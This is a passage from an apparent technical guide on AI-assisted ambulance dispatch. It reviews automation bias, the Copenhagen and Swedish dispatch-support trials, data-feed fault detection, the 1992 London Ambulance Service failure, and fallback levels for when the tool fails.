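Reviewers tend to look at overrides because they stand out, but an approved bad recommendation looks like any other acceptance in the log. Finding these approvals takes a large sample. If 1% of acceptances are bad, a random sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of containing at least one, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. To find more of them, the service can also review the acceptances most likely to be bad, such as those made within two seconds of the list appearing, those that relied on an old position,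 and those where a crew radioed an objection afterwards.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias takes two forms. A dispatcher may accept a bad recommendation without checking it, for example by sending an ambulance whose crew has just told her they won't be ready for ten minutes. She may also miss something because the tool didn't flag it, such as an available helicopter missing from its ranking.

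Even a diligent dispatcher can develop this bias. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is bad and a dispatcher receives 50 a shift. She sees a bad one about every 20 shifts, and checking the rest takes time and finds nothing. The more reliable the tool is, the more she learns from experience to stop checking. Training can give her some of the missing practice at catching errors if the service plants bad recommendations in simulated incidents. Planting them in live calls would be too dangerous.

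The opposite failure is ignoring good advice, and dispatchers learn to do this just as readily when a tool is unreliable. A dispatcher who has dismissed eight false alarms in a row will probably dismiss the ninth alarm too, even if it is real.

Many services will want to watch the compliance rate, the share of recommendations that dispatchers follow. It can't detect either failure. Imagine two control rooms that each receive 900 good recommendations and 100 bad ones:

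| | Good recommendations followed | Bad recommendations followed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 850 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 86% |
| Room 2 | 774 of 900 | 86 of 100 | 86% |

The dispatchers in room 1 catch nearly all the bad advice. Those in room 2 follow 86% of recommendations, whether good or bad, so they approve 86 bad ones and reject 126 good ones. Both rooms have the same compliance rate, so to tell them apart, reviewers have to judge which recommendations were good without knowing what the dispatcher did.

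The compliance rate also counts decisions that the tool didn't change. If dispatchers would have sent the recommended unit anyway in 85% of incidents, a compliance rate of 86% means they hardly use the advice. The service needs to know how often dispatchers choose the same unit as the tool when they can't see its recommendation. Silent running or a randomised trial can measure this.

### The trial evidence

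Such trials are rare. Of the five studies of dispatch support in Lee and colleagues' review, three used only past data. A fourth gave written scenarios to GPT-4o Mini, a small language model from 2024, which agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous. Only the fifth, a randomised Swedish trial, gave advice to working dispatchers. The review's other randomised trial is the one from Copenhagen. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a broader review, also found few dispatch studies that tested a tool prospectively.

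### Copenhagen: alerts for cardiac arrest

In Copenhagen, the nurses and paramedics who question emergency callers also send the ambulances. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a tool with these dispatchers from September 2018 to December 2019. The tool transcribed emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly showed or hid an alert on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who followed it were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

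The main analysis covered 654 calls on which the tool had suspected an arrest and the Danish register later confirmed one.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Mean time to recognition (minutes) | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant (*p* = 0.15 for recognition), so the trial didn't show that the tool changed what dispatchers did. The tool was about as accurate on live calls as on past ones, recognising 85.0% of arrests compared with 84.1%. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests on the live calls.

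One explanation is the number of false alerts. Only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls the tool processed concerned an arrest that the trial counted. The tool flagged 85.0% of these (about 940) and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other calls (about 4,370). Only 17.8% of its alerts were therefore correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. If the alerts were spread evenly, each dispatcher saw about 40 in 16 months, and about 33 were false.

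The instructions may also have weakened the alerts. Zicari and colleagues, whose team included two of the trial's researchers, report that dispatchers who saw an alert had to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Some patients gasp after a cardiac arrest, and a bystander can mistake this for normal breathing. A caller who has already said "yes, he's breathing" may well repeat it, giving the dispatcher another reason to dismiss a correct alert. The tool gave no explanation that the dispatcher could weigh against the caller's answer.

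The alerts also had little room to help. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all the arrests, but 90.5% of those in the trial for which the tool raised an alert that was hidden from them. The trial's exclusions may account for some of that gap, but it suggests that the tool mostly detected arrests that a dispatcher would recognise anyway. Seeing the alert sped up recognition by about two seconds on average, from 22 seconds after the alert to 20.

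Blomberg and colleagues found no significant improvement in recognition, but they had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points. From a baseline of 90.5%, even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

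Blomberg and colleagues also estimated the effect of dispatchers acting on every alert. The dispatchers would have recognised the 54 arrests they missed in the trial, and in the group with visible alerts they would have recognised the others about 20 seconds sooner. They would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more patients who weren't in arrest, raising siren dispatches by 2.7%. That is 28 unnecessary responses for each additional arrest recognised. Survival after a cardiac arrest outside hospital is generally below 10%, so the number of extra responses for each life saved would be much higher. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the extra ambulances would have been needed elsewhere, which the estimate leaves out.

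The researchers attribute the result mainly to dispatchers not following the alerts, and regret not training them more. The training consisted of one-hour sessions at four staff meetings, followed by a month in which every alert was visible. The dispatchers had also helped design the alert, but this didn't guarantee that they would act on it.

The tool was also often unavailable because its servers were too small, and it processed only 74.7% of the 226,130 calls received during the trial. The downtime affected calls with and without an arrest equally, so it didn't distort the comparison, and the researchers extended the trial to make up the numbers. But if the tool recognises 85.0% of arrests in the calls it processes, and processes 74.7% of calls, it recognises about 63% of all arrests, fewer than the dispatchers did unaided. Copenhagen put the tool into routine use in autumn 2020, before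 the trial's results appeared.

### Sweden: which patient gets the next ambulance

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the second trial, MADLAD, which took place in Uppsala and Västmanland. In the control rooms there, two or three nurses take the calls and one dispatcher sends the ambulances. When an ambulance came free and at least two low-priority adults were waiting, the dispatcher could tick their names and press a button. A server then showed or withheld the tool's advice at random.

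The tool used the nurses' recorded answers and typed notes to predict four things: abnormal findings when the crew arrived, transport to hospital with sirens on, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission or death. It combined these into a risk score, giving the first the most weight. The screen marked the patient with the highest score, in red if the tool's confidence was high and in orange if it was lower. The dispatcher could click for more detail. With or without the advice, the dispatcher then talked to the nurses before deciding.

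The researchers judged each choice by the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as pulse, temperature and consciousness. They counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose score was highest when a crew measured it. Ties also counted as correct. The trial analysed 1,245 situations.

| Who chose the patient | Sickest patient served first |
|---|---|
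| Chance | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the advice | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the advice | 68.3% |
| The tool, if dispatchers had always followed it (estimate) | 72.2% |

Unaided dispatchers were right 6.8 percentage points more often than chance, and the advice nearly doubled that margin. The odds of a correct choice were 28% higher with the advice (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). That interval ranges from no benefit to a gain of about 11 percentage points in correct choices.

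Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the tool recommended in 80.9% of situations when they saw its advice, and in 54.0% when they did not. The advice therefore seems to have changed about 27 in every 100 decisions and made about six more of them correct. In many of the other changed decisions, the patients may have had equal scores, or one wrong choice may have replaced another.

The decision was also faster with the advice. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds, compared with 202 seconds without it. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The advice may have settled unproductive discussions, or it may have cut short some that would have caught its mistakes.

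### How firm the Swedish result is

The researchers planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. This is less worrying than stopping because the results looked good, but the smaller sample made the estimate less precise.

The dispatchers also seem to have tried to get round the randomisation. In 350 of the 1,845 randomised situations, the dispatcher ran another comparison that included the same patients without having sent any of them an ambulance. The server had assigned 200 of the 350 to the group without advice, more than chance would readily explain, which suggests that some dispatchers wanted the advice. The researchers had expected repeat attempts, and their software gave the same answer to anyone who repeated a comparison with the same patients, but a dispatcher could get a different answer by adding a patient. They excluded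 these situations, and the remaining groups were uneven, with 660 situations with advice and 585 without. The patients in the two groups were similar, so the effect on the result may be small.

The *p*-value of 0.047 is fragile. After adding hospital records, the researchers still lacked 4% to 5% of the vital signs, so they used multiple imputation, in which software fills the gaps with plausible values drawn at random, repeats this several times and pools the results. The draws depend on a starting number called a seed, and Spangler and colleagues report that changing it can move the result to either side of the usual threshold of 0.05. Crossing that threshold because of a different seed neither proves nor rules out a benefit. The trial suggests a gain of about six points, but a second trial could plausibly find half that or none.

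Two secondary results also favored the advice. Dispatchers at the first site made the better choice in 69.6% of situations with the advice and 63.0% without it, when the researchers judged them by the outcomes that the tool predicts. The difference in early warning score between the patients served first and the others was larger with the advice, but not significantly (*p* = 0.086). Lee and colleagues rate this trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns.

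### When the Swedish dispatchers overrode the tool

Dispatchers overrode the advice in 19.1% of the 660 situations, or about 126. Following it every time would have raised the share of correct choices from 68.3% to 72.2%, a gain of about 26 situations. The overrides therefore led to a net loss of roughly one correct choice for every five overrides, after counting those that corrected wrong advice.

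The dispatchers weren't necessarily careless. The early warning score is based on vital signs, so sending the ambulance to someone in severe pain with a broken hip counts for little. The tool tended to favour patients with breathing trouble or fever, which do affect those signs. The measurement may also be biased towards the tool, because when a dispatcher overrode it, the patient it had chosen waited longer. If that patient got worse while waiting, the higher score made the tool's choice look right.

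Dispatchers followed the tool about equally often when it was confident (81.7% of situations) and when it wasn't (80.3%), like room 2 in the invented example. The confidence display should have helped them decide when to override, because the tool's choice was correct in 78.5% of situations when it was confident and 67.4% when it wasn't. The trial doesn't show why the display made so little difference. Red and orange may both have looked like warnings, or dispatchers may have been unsure what to do differently when they saw orange.

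If the dispatchers had always followed the confident advice and otherwise chosen as they did, 71.8% of choices would have been correct, almost as many as with full compliance. Nearly all the loss from overrides therefore came when the tool was confident. A service might ask dispatchers to pause before overriding confident advice, but slowing overrides has its own dangers, and the estimate comes from an analysis that the researchers devised after the trial. Training dispatchers on examples of both display colours would be a safer first step.

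Spangler and colleagues found no significant change in compliance over time. However, they estimated that the odds of dispatchers following the tool fell by 2% each month, with a confidence interval that only just included no change (*p* = 0.07). Over the trial's 46 months, that rate would take compliance from about 87% to 73%. A service that uses such a tool for years should keep measuring compliance, because a fall could mean that dispatchers are losing trust in the tool or learning when it is wrong.

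### Why the Swedish compliance rate doesn't apply to units

Before pressing the button for the tool's advice, dispatchers in Sweden had to rule out situations in which something other than illness should determine the choice between patients. The tool therefore never advised on situations where the patients' locations affected the choice, where one patient was lying outdoors in the cold or already had a nurse present, or where the calls had come more than 30 minutes apart.

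These are the situations in which a dispatcher most often knows better than software that is given only medical answers. The 80.9% therefore describes how dispatchers treated a medical opinion after setting the practical problems aside. A tool that recommends units can't leave those problems out, because it advises on positions, roads and crews. Dispatchers would probably override such a tool more often, and more of their overrides would be right. The estimate of 72.2% also doesn't show what would happen if a computer ranked every waiting patient without a person first removing the unsuitable cases.

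The two trials also differ in too many ways to show why only the Swedish tool changed decisions. Swedish dispatchers asked for advice when they had a choice to make, while the Copenhagen alert arrived in the middle of a conversation. The Swedish advice was right far more often. The Swedish patients had a low priority and typically waited 45 minutes for an ambulance, so there was time to talk. A unit recommendation, like the Swedish advice, would arrive when the dispatcher has to choose, but for a cardiac arrest the dispatcher would be under time pressure, as in Copenhagen.

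### Advice on where ambulances should wait

Relocation means moving a free ambulance to a place where the next call is likely. Research on it is extensive but mostly theoretical. *Dynamic ambulance relocation* (Becker, Kurland and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 papers, most of which used mathematical models to calculate the best positions.

The closest thing to a field test of vehicle advice is a 12-week pilot in late 2015 in Flevoland, a Dutch region with up to 14 ambulances. *Ambulance Dispatch Center Pilots Proactive Relocation Policies to Enhance Effectiveness* (van Buuren, Jagtenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how an arrow on the dispatcher's screen showed which ambulance to move and where. The dispatcher made the decision, but the rules required her to follow the arrow unless she had information that the software lacked, such as that a shift was about to end.

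In the first three weeks the control room followed every proposal and made 480 moves, compared with about 420 in a normal three-week period. Complaints from the crews revealed that this was too many. The researchers then suppressed proposals with too little expected benefit, and the number of moves fell to between 328 and 360.

The share of urgent calls that an ambulance reached within 15 minutes rose from 94.4% earlier in the year to between 96.0% and 97.3% during the pilot, so late arrivals fell from 5.6% to about 3.2%. Van Buuren and colleagues credit the software, and note that the region made no other operational change that year. But the pilot had no control group, the service had been improving since 2010, and the crews were on strike for the last three of the pilot's four stages. The software may well have helped, but it's impossible to tell from these figures by how much.

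Because the dispatchers had been told to comply, their perfect compliance is also weak evidence that they agreed with the proposals. Some disliked the idea at first, fearing that the software would tell them how to do their jobs, but later rated it very good. They reported that the proposals often matched their own judgement, and that some of those that didn't turned out to be better. The paper gives no compliance rate for the later stages, but states that any move the dispatchers made matched a proposal and that they sometimes had to ignore proposals because of working-hours rules.

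When the arrow pointed to a crew near the end of its shift, the dispatchers also sometimes compromised by sending another ambulance from the same station. A log would record this as an override, although they had followed the advice except for the choice of crew. A service that counts overrides needs a separate code for such swaps.

If a dispatcher made a different move from the one proposed, the software accepted it as the new situation and calculated another proposal. That works well for relocation, where each move changes which one should come next. After a dispatcher overrides a recommendation on an emergency call, the tool should also recalculate cover for everyone else, but it shouldn't keep recommending that she recall the ambulance she has just sent. She can usually correct a mistaken relocation before anyone calls, whereas sending the wrong ambulance to a cardiac arrest affects a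 patient who is already waiting.

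## Detecting late, wrong or missing data

A dispatcher can catch a bad recommendation only if she has information that the tool lacks. When vehicle positions are wrong she may have none, because the map on her screen usually relies on the same AVL feed. If the feed puts ambulance A two streets from the patient when it is across the river, the map will show the same wrong position and the recommendation will look right. The service therefore needs automatic checks on the data.

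### How each feed fails

A recommendation tool typically depends on five continuous data feeds: vehicle positions, unit status, incidents, the road network and traffic. A feed can stop, run late, repeat an old value, deliver a wrong one, or omit data for some vehicles or roads while the rest arrives normally.

Most vehicles get their position from GPS satellites and send it to the control room over a radio or mobile network. CISA's *Global Positioning System (GPS) for Public Safety Location Services* (2024) explains that receivers can lose the satellites in tunnels and inside buildings. When Iowa's statewide radio system is busy, voice calls take capacity from data, which can delay the positions. Positions can also be wrong. *Travel time estimation for ambulances using Bayesian data augmentation* reports location and speed errors in the GPS records of Toronto's ambulances. A frozen receiver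 is harder to notice because it can send the same coordinates every few seconds with a new time, making a moving vehicle appear parked.

If a crew doesn't press a status button or the message gets lost, the crew's old status can stay on the screen for hours. If the link between CAD and the tool breaks, new incidents stop appearing, which looks like a quiet night.

The road map is usually updated only occasionally, and it gradually goes out of date between updates. NHS England (2015) warned of reports that crews had been delayed because some ambulances' satellite navigation lacked new locations. Traffic data often come from an outside company. A live tool that kept requesting new predictions, as Lin and colleagues' simulator did, would need a constant internet connection. If the connection failed at 09:00 and the tool kept the last speeds it had received, it would still be using rush-hour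 speeds at noon.

### Why partial loss is worse than total loss

Losing the positions of some ambulances is harder to notice than losing all of them, which leaves the map empty. If the positions of 6 out of 40 ambulances are missing, the tool still ranks the other 34 and displays a list that looks normal. If each ambulance is equally likely to be the nearest to the next patient, the nearest one is missing from the list in 15% of incidents. The recommended ambulance may still arrive when the tool predicted, in which case nobody learns that another crew was closer.

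Something similar happens in Iowa, where some terminals can't process all the vehicle positions at once. According to CISA, the state patrol may see its own vehicles but only some of the local ones.

A simple check is to compare the number of vehicles on the shift roster with the number that have reported recently. The screen can then show "34 of 40 reporting" beside the recommendation and list the six missing vehicles.

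### Checks on each value

Every value needs two timestamps, one for when it was measured and one for when it arrived. If a vehicle measures its position at 14:30 and the message waits two minutes for a free radio channel, software that records only the arrival time will treat the position as new. The vehicle's clock also has to match the control room's, because a clock that runs five minutes fast makes old positions look current.

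*Modelling Metropolitan-area Ambulance Mobility under Blue Light Conditions* describes London ambulances that send their position only when they start to move and every 15 seconds while moving. If one has sent nothing for ten minutes, it may be parked or its transmitter may be dead, and the timestamp of its last report doesn't show which. A short signal sent at regular intervals, say once a minute, even while parked, helps distinguish the two. An old position with a recent signal suggests a parked vehicle, while a missing signal means that nobody knows where the vehicle is. Without such a signal, alarms based only on the age of the position are unreliable. Digital Matter, which makes tracking devices, notes in its troubleshooting guide that this age keeps rising on some parked devices and that age alerts can go off unexpectedly.

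Some vehicles can also use dead reckoning to estimate their position for a while after losing the satellite signal. This method adds the distance and direction travelled to the last known position. Los Angeles County's fire department uses it as a backup, and the London ambulances carry motion and wheel-speed sensors that could support it. The error grows as the vehicle travels, so the screen should mark these positions as estimates.

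Plausibility limits catch some wrong values. If two positions recorded 30 seconds apart are 5 km from each other, the vehicle must have travelled at 600 km/h for both to be right. The software can also reject positions in the sea or those based on too few satellites. Powerfleet's fleet-tracking software filters positions by satellite count by default, with a threshold of four.

A plausibility filter can cause two problems. When it rejects a position, the previous one stays on the map, so the software has to keep tracking how old that position is. And if the previous position was wrong, every correct one that follows will look like an impossible jump, so the filter should accept a new location once several reports in a row agree on it.

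Comparing a vehicle's recorded status with its movement can reveal faults in both. Unified Fire Authority's *VECC Updates*, a memo to fire crews in Utah, describes an automatic status update when a fire engine with no incident travels 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) from its station. Crews on a call still press the buttons themselves. The same comparison can flag an ambulance marked "at hospital" that is moving at 50 km/h. The crew have probably finished and forgotten to press the button, but they may be taking the patient to another hospital, so the software should prompt someone to ask them instead of marking them as free.

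How long a gap between incidents suggests a fault depends on how busy the control room is. With an average of 20 calls an hour arriving at random, the chance of none in 15 minutes is *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, so a gap that long probably means a fault. At 4 a.m., with four calls an hour, the chance is *e*⁻¹, or 37%. A more reliable check is for CAD to send the tool a dummy incident every minute and number all its messages, so that a jump from 1041 to 1043 shows that one is missing.

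### How old is too old

A unit moving at 60 km/h may be 3 km from where the map shows it if its last position is three minutes old. It will arrive three minutes earlier than estimated if it has been driving straight towards the patient, or about three minutes later, plus the time it takes to turn round, if it has been driving away. An old position can therefore make the estimated arrival time wrong by roughly the position's age in either direction. If two moving ambulances have estimated arrival times a minute apart, positions slightly more than 30 seconds old could be enough to rank them in the wrong order.

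The limit cannot be shorter than the interval between vehicle reports. The hospital district in Montgomery County, Texas, one of CISA's examples, set its radios to report every 30 minutes in normal conditions and allowed for every two minutes in an emergency. A vehicle moving at 60 km/h would travel 30 km or 2 km between those reports. The district used the positions mainly to keep track of its people and had not yet fully connected them to CAD. A tool would need more frequent reports to rank moving ambulances.

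A very short limit produces false alarms. Suppose 40 ambulances are moving, each reports every 15 seconds, and 5% of reports get lost at random. An alarm after one missing report would go off about 480 times an hour. Waiting for two missing reports in a row cuts this to 24, and waiting for three cuts it to about one. After three missing reports, the last known position would be at least 45 seconds old, and an ambulance at 60 km/h travels 750 metres in that time. Real losses come in clusters, because a vehicle in a tunnel misses several reports in a row. The service should therefore count losses in its own logs during silent running before choosing a limit.

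Each feed needs its own limit. Those in this table are illustrative.

| Feed | Fault that looks normal | Check | Age limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | A dead transmitter looks like a parked vehicle | Regular signal; plausible speed and place | 45 seconds if moving; two missed signals if parked |
| Unit status | A free crew looks busy | Comparison with movement | Ask the crew after 40 minutes at hospital |
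| Incidents | A broken link looks like a quiet night | Dummy incidents; numbered messages | Two minutes without a dummy incident |
| Road network | A closed road looks open | Comparison with the routes crews drive | One day for closures; three months for the map |
| Traffic | Old speeds look current | Comparison with the speeds of the service's own vehicles | Ten minutes |

Unlike the other data, a crew's status can remain true for hours. A crew may really have been at the hospital for 50 minutes, so exceeding the time limit is a reason to ask them but doesn't show that the status is wrong. APCO International lists user-configurable timers for each status among the functions a CAD system could have.

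### Keeping an uncertain unit on the list

Suppose ambulance A is six minutes from the patient and its position is current. Ambulance D's last known position is five minutes away but three minutes old, so D might take two to eight minutes to arrive. If the tool drops D from the list, it may hide the nearest ambulance, but if it shows D at "5 minutes" with no warning, it ranks D first based on a position D may have left.

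Commercial software handles outdated vehicle positions in ways that would not all suit dispatch. Oracle's *Rules to Determine Resource Location* covers a product that schedules workers such as repair technicians. When a worker's GPS position is more than 20 minutes old, the product uses the worker's starting location instead. For an ambulance, the same rule would show it at its station, which is plausible but could be badly wrong. Think GIS's *AVL Source Setup*, a manual for mapping software, describes leaving a vehicle that has stopped reporting on the map at its last known location for a set time, with an option to turn it grey. If it weren't grey, a dispatcher couldn't tell it from a vehicle that had reported seconds ago.

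The safer choice is to keep D on the list in grey, with its range of two to eight minutes and the age of its position, rather than rank it first on the old estimate. The dispatcher can then radio the crew to ask where they are. That may be worth ten seconds of her time when A is known to be six minutes away, but it would not be if D were 40 minutes away.

### Telling a feed failure from drift

A tool's travel-time model can also become less accurate while every feed works, because it was trained on past drives and the city has since changed. For example, the council may lower speed limits, a hospital may move its emergency entrance, or a new housing estate may add traffic. This gradual loss of accuracy is called model drift. Age limits on data won't detect it, because the data are current and correct.

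To track drift, the service compares the predicted time of each completed drive with the actual time. The average signed difference shows whether predictions have become too short or too long. If individual errors have a standard deviation of two minutes and crews make 500 drives a week, the weekly average has a standard error of 120/√500, or about 5.4 seconds, so a drift of 15 seconds stands out within a week or two. Detecting that drift at three standard errors requires (3 × 120/15)² = 576 drives, which would take more than six months in a district with 20 drives a week.

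The service should compare each month's error with the error in a fixed period, such as the silent run. If the error grows by two seconds a month, no month looks much worse than the one before, but after a year the error has grown by 24 seconds. If the tool displays ranges that should contain 90% of arrivals, the service can also count how many arrivals fall inside them. Of 500 drives, about 450 should, and a count below 430 would be hard to explain by chance.

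How quickly errors increase helps to identify the cause. An overnight jump suggests a broken feed, a new map or a software update, while a rise over months suggests drift. The service can also rerun the tool every week on a stored set of old incidents. If the answers change when the inputs have not, someone has altered the software or its settings.

Some apparent drift comes from changes in how times are recorded. If crews start pressing the arrival button when they reach the patient instead of when they park, every drive will seem to take longer, and retraining the model on those times would make its estimates worse. The researchers in the Swedish trial retrained their tool when they suspected drift. Before the service does the same, it should check the button presses against vehicle positions. As in a back-test, the comparison covers only the drives that crews made, so it can miss errors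 on other routes.

### Damaging the feeds on purpose

In a replay of past incidents, testers can delay all vehicle positions by one, two and five minutes, freeze one vehicle's position, remove a tenth of the fleet, swap the call signs of two crews, or hold traffic at its 09:00 speeds until noon. Because they know which faults they put in, they can measure how many the tool flagged, how long it took to flag each one and, most importantly, how often the top recommendation changed without a warning.

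During silent running, testers can do the same with live data by running two copies of the tool, one on the normal feeds and the other on a damaged version. When the two recommend different units, the damage has changed the recommendation. The testers must damage only the data sent to the second copy, never the feeds that the control room uses.

The tests should include the return of a feed after a break. After ten minutes, hundreds of delayed messages may arrive at once, and a tool that processes them in order of arrival could record the whole fleet as being where it was ten minutes earlier. Faults also tend to coincide, so testers should try several together under a heavy load. A storm, for example, can knock out radio masts and close roads in the same hour that it doubles the number of calls.

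### London, October and November 1992

South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes a dispatch system that went live without such tests. London's control room handled 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day on paper forms, which a conveyor belt carried to the staff who chose the ambulances. Management wanted software to propose an ambulance for most calls. It gave suppliers a non-negotiable deadline of 8 January 1992, although consultants had advised allowing 19 months even for a ready-made package. The service chose a bid about £700,000 lower than the next one, led by a small software company with no experience of similar systems.

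The design relied on near-perfect information about the position and status of every ambulance, but months of partial use in 1992 showed that it would not get this. Status reports from crews were often incomplete, radio channels were overloaded when shifts changed, and some positions were wrong because of faulty equipment or poor reception. An error in a formula made the software miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet, and nobody corrected it until October. The inquiry concluded that an automated test could have included failures like these, but it found no evidence that one had. Suppliers also kept changing the software, so nobody tested the system as a whole. When it went live, 81 reported faults were still open, and the ambulance service had rated 46 of them serious enough to worsen its service to patients.

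The service had planned to introduce the whole system in one phase. After missing the January deadline, it instead brought in parts of the system division by division, with paper copies and staff who could correct the computer's records and override its proposals. At 07:00 on 26 October, it switched all of London to the full system at once. From then on, staff used only the allocations that the computer proposed. Some call-takers could send an ambulance themselves if the computer proposed one less than 11 minutes away. A person still accepted the proposals but had little to check them against, because there was no paper backup and a new room layout separated the staff who allocated ambulances from the radio operators who spoke to the crews.

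The morning began quietly, and staff coped with the errors. As incidents increased, each problem made the others worse:

1. The computer had the wrong position or status for a growing number of ambulances. It sent some that were not the closest and sent several to the same incident.
2. It put incidents that crews had already attended back on the waiting list, and issued exception messages, which asked staff to sort out records that didn't agree. Messages that nobody dealt with generated more messages.
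3. The growing lists slowed the computer down and scrolled off the top of the screen, where staff could miss them.
4. Patients waited, and callers rang again to ask where the ambulance was. These calls tied up the call-takers, and the average time before someone answered peaked at about ten minutes.
5. Frustrated crews may have pressed their buttons in the wrong order or taken a different vehicle from the one assigned, which gave the computer more wrong data.

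Attempts to relieve the pressure could add to it. At one point, staff cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance. Staff also had instructions to keep radio conversations to a minimum. More orders reached crews' terminals, but nobody was correcting the wrong ones by voice. A manager who watched only the number of orders delivered would have thought the system was improving.

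Management blamed unusually high demand and deliberate misuse by crews. The inquiry found that the service carried fewer patients on both days than its October average, and that repeat calls and duplicates accounted for much of the increase in calls. It found only circumstantial evidence of misuse, and judged that misuse would have been one of many causes. In Parliament's official record, Hansard (1993), the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, admitted that her earlier explanation of too many calls was "not strictly accurate". She attributed the failure on 26 October to imperfect information and the exception messages that followed.

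On those two days the computer largely did what its designers had intended. The inquiry recommended introducing any new system in stages. Staff would first get reliable positions and status to use with their own judgement. Automatic proposals would come later, initially "only as suggestions to human allocators".

The crash on 4 November had a different cause. The control room had by then returned to a partly manual method, in which staff used the computer to take and print calls, then chose ambulances by contacting the nearest station. Shortly after 2 a.m., the system slowed and then locked up. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in some code that used a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance was sent out and never released it. A chart of free memory would have shown it falling for weeks, but checks on ambulance positions and status would not have caught the problem.

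A second server should have taken over, but the supplier had designed that changeover for the paperless system and had never set it up for the version with printers. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry found no record that anyone had tested it. Staff listened to the voice recordings to make sure they had lost no calls, then switched to paper. Few calls were coming in at that hour, so the disruption was small.

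Neither the inquiry nor any coroner it knew of had established that a late ambulance caused a death. Accounts of the case often claim that the failure killed 20 or 30 people, but no such finding supports those figures. The inquiry reported that coroners' courts, which investigate unexplained deaths in England, had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service for a patient's death in any of them. Some members of Parliament were not satisfied. One named three constituents who had died after long waits, including a man whose wife had waited eight minutes for someone to answer her emergency call, though he didn't say whether they had died during the October failure. The delays could still have caused harm without a coroner finding it, since the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls within minutes.

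## Falling back when the tool or its data fail

The basic design rule is that dispatch must continue if the tool fails without warning, because emergency calls keep coming. A fallback is a simpler way of working, used when a check finds a dead data feed or the tool stops responding. A service needs several fallbacks, because losing traffic data is far less serious than losing the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system.

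### Keeping the tool beside CAD

The tool should run on its own servers and work from a copy of CAD's data. When the call-taker enters the incident about the father with chest pain, CAD displays its ordinary list of units at once and requests a recommendation from the tool. If the recommendation arrives within a time limit, say five seconds, and the dispatcher hasn't started to select a unit, CAD adds it to the screen. CAD discards any recommendation that arrives later. The dispatcher can send a unit from the ordinary list without waiting for the tool.

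A worse design shows no list until the tool responds. If CAD waited up to 30 seconds each time, a dispatcher handling one incident a minute would lose half her time whenever the tool hung.

Separate servers matter because a minor task can use up the computing power that CAD needs. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) attributes the outage to a clean-up process in CAD's database, which used all the available capacity on the busiest night of the year. A tool that searched the same database for every incident could overload it in the same way. The service can test the separation by disconnecting the tool during a quiet shift and timing how long dispatchers take to send units.

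### Four levels of fallback

The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Resiliency Compendium* refers 911 centres to a communications plan with four layers: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A recommendation tool can also have four layers. The triggers in this table are illustrative.

| Level | Data it needs | Trigger | How staff learn of it | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
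| 1. Full recommendations | All five feeds and a demand forecast | Normal working | The screen reads "Full advice" | Nothing |
| 2. CAD ranks units by fixed travel times | Positions, status, incidents and a stored table of times | Traffic data over ten minutes old, or three requests to the tool unanswered | An amber bar reads "Usual travel times, no cover advice" | Warning of today's jams; advice on cover for the next call |
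| 3. Response plan or nearest station | The incident's type and address; crew status | Positions missing for a fifth of the fleet | A red bar reads "Positions unreliable, using response plan" | Sight of units that are away from their stations |
| 4. Paper, maps and radio | Telephones, radio, printed forms, plans and maps | CAD stops, or becomes too slow to use | The supervisor tells the room and radios every crew | Speed, and a shared view of incidents and units |

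CAD has to store the travel-time table, which might give the usual time between each pair of districts at each hour of the week. If the table is stored inside the tool instead, the control room loses both when the tool fails and has to go straight to the response plan, even though it still has good vehicle positions.

Dropping from level 1 to level 2 may make little difference where ambulances are plentiful, since planning ahead hardly changed response times in the Nashville test with every station in use. Dropping to level 3 probably matters more, because fixed regions did much worse than predicted travel times in the Hong Kong simulation. Fixed regions could do even worse in a real city, because a plan based on stations ignores the location of the many free crews on the road.

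Even so, the response plan is safer than a ranking based on positions that are mostly wrong. If only a few vehicles' positions are missing, the control room can stay at its current level. At level 3, dispatchers can radio crews who may be closer than the station on the plan.

### London on paper, 1 January 2017

Level 4 can work badly on a busy night even if it works well on a quiet one. London's ambulance service normally receives 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., but on New Year's Day it regularly receives more than 2,500. At about 00:30 on 1 January 2017, its CAD became too slow to use. A software upgrade 18 months earlier had stopped the database from properly emptying its "recycle bin", where it kept deleted data, and the heavy load that night made the problem critical.

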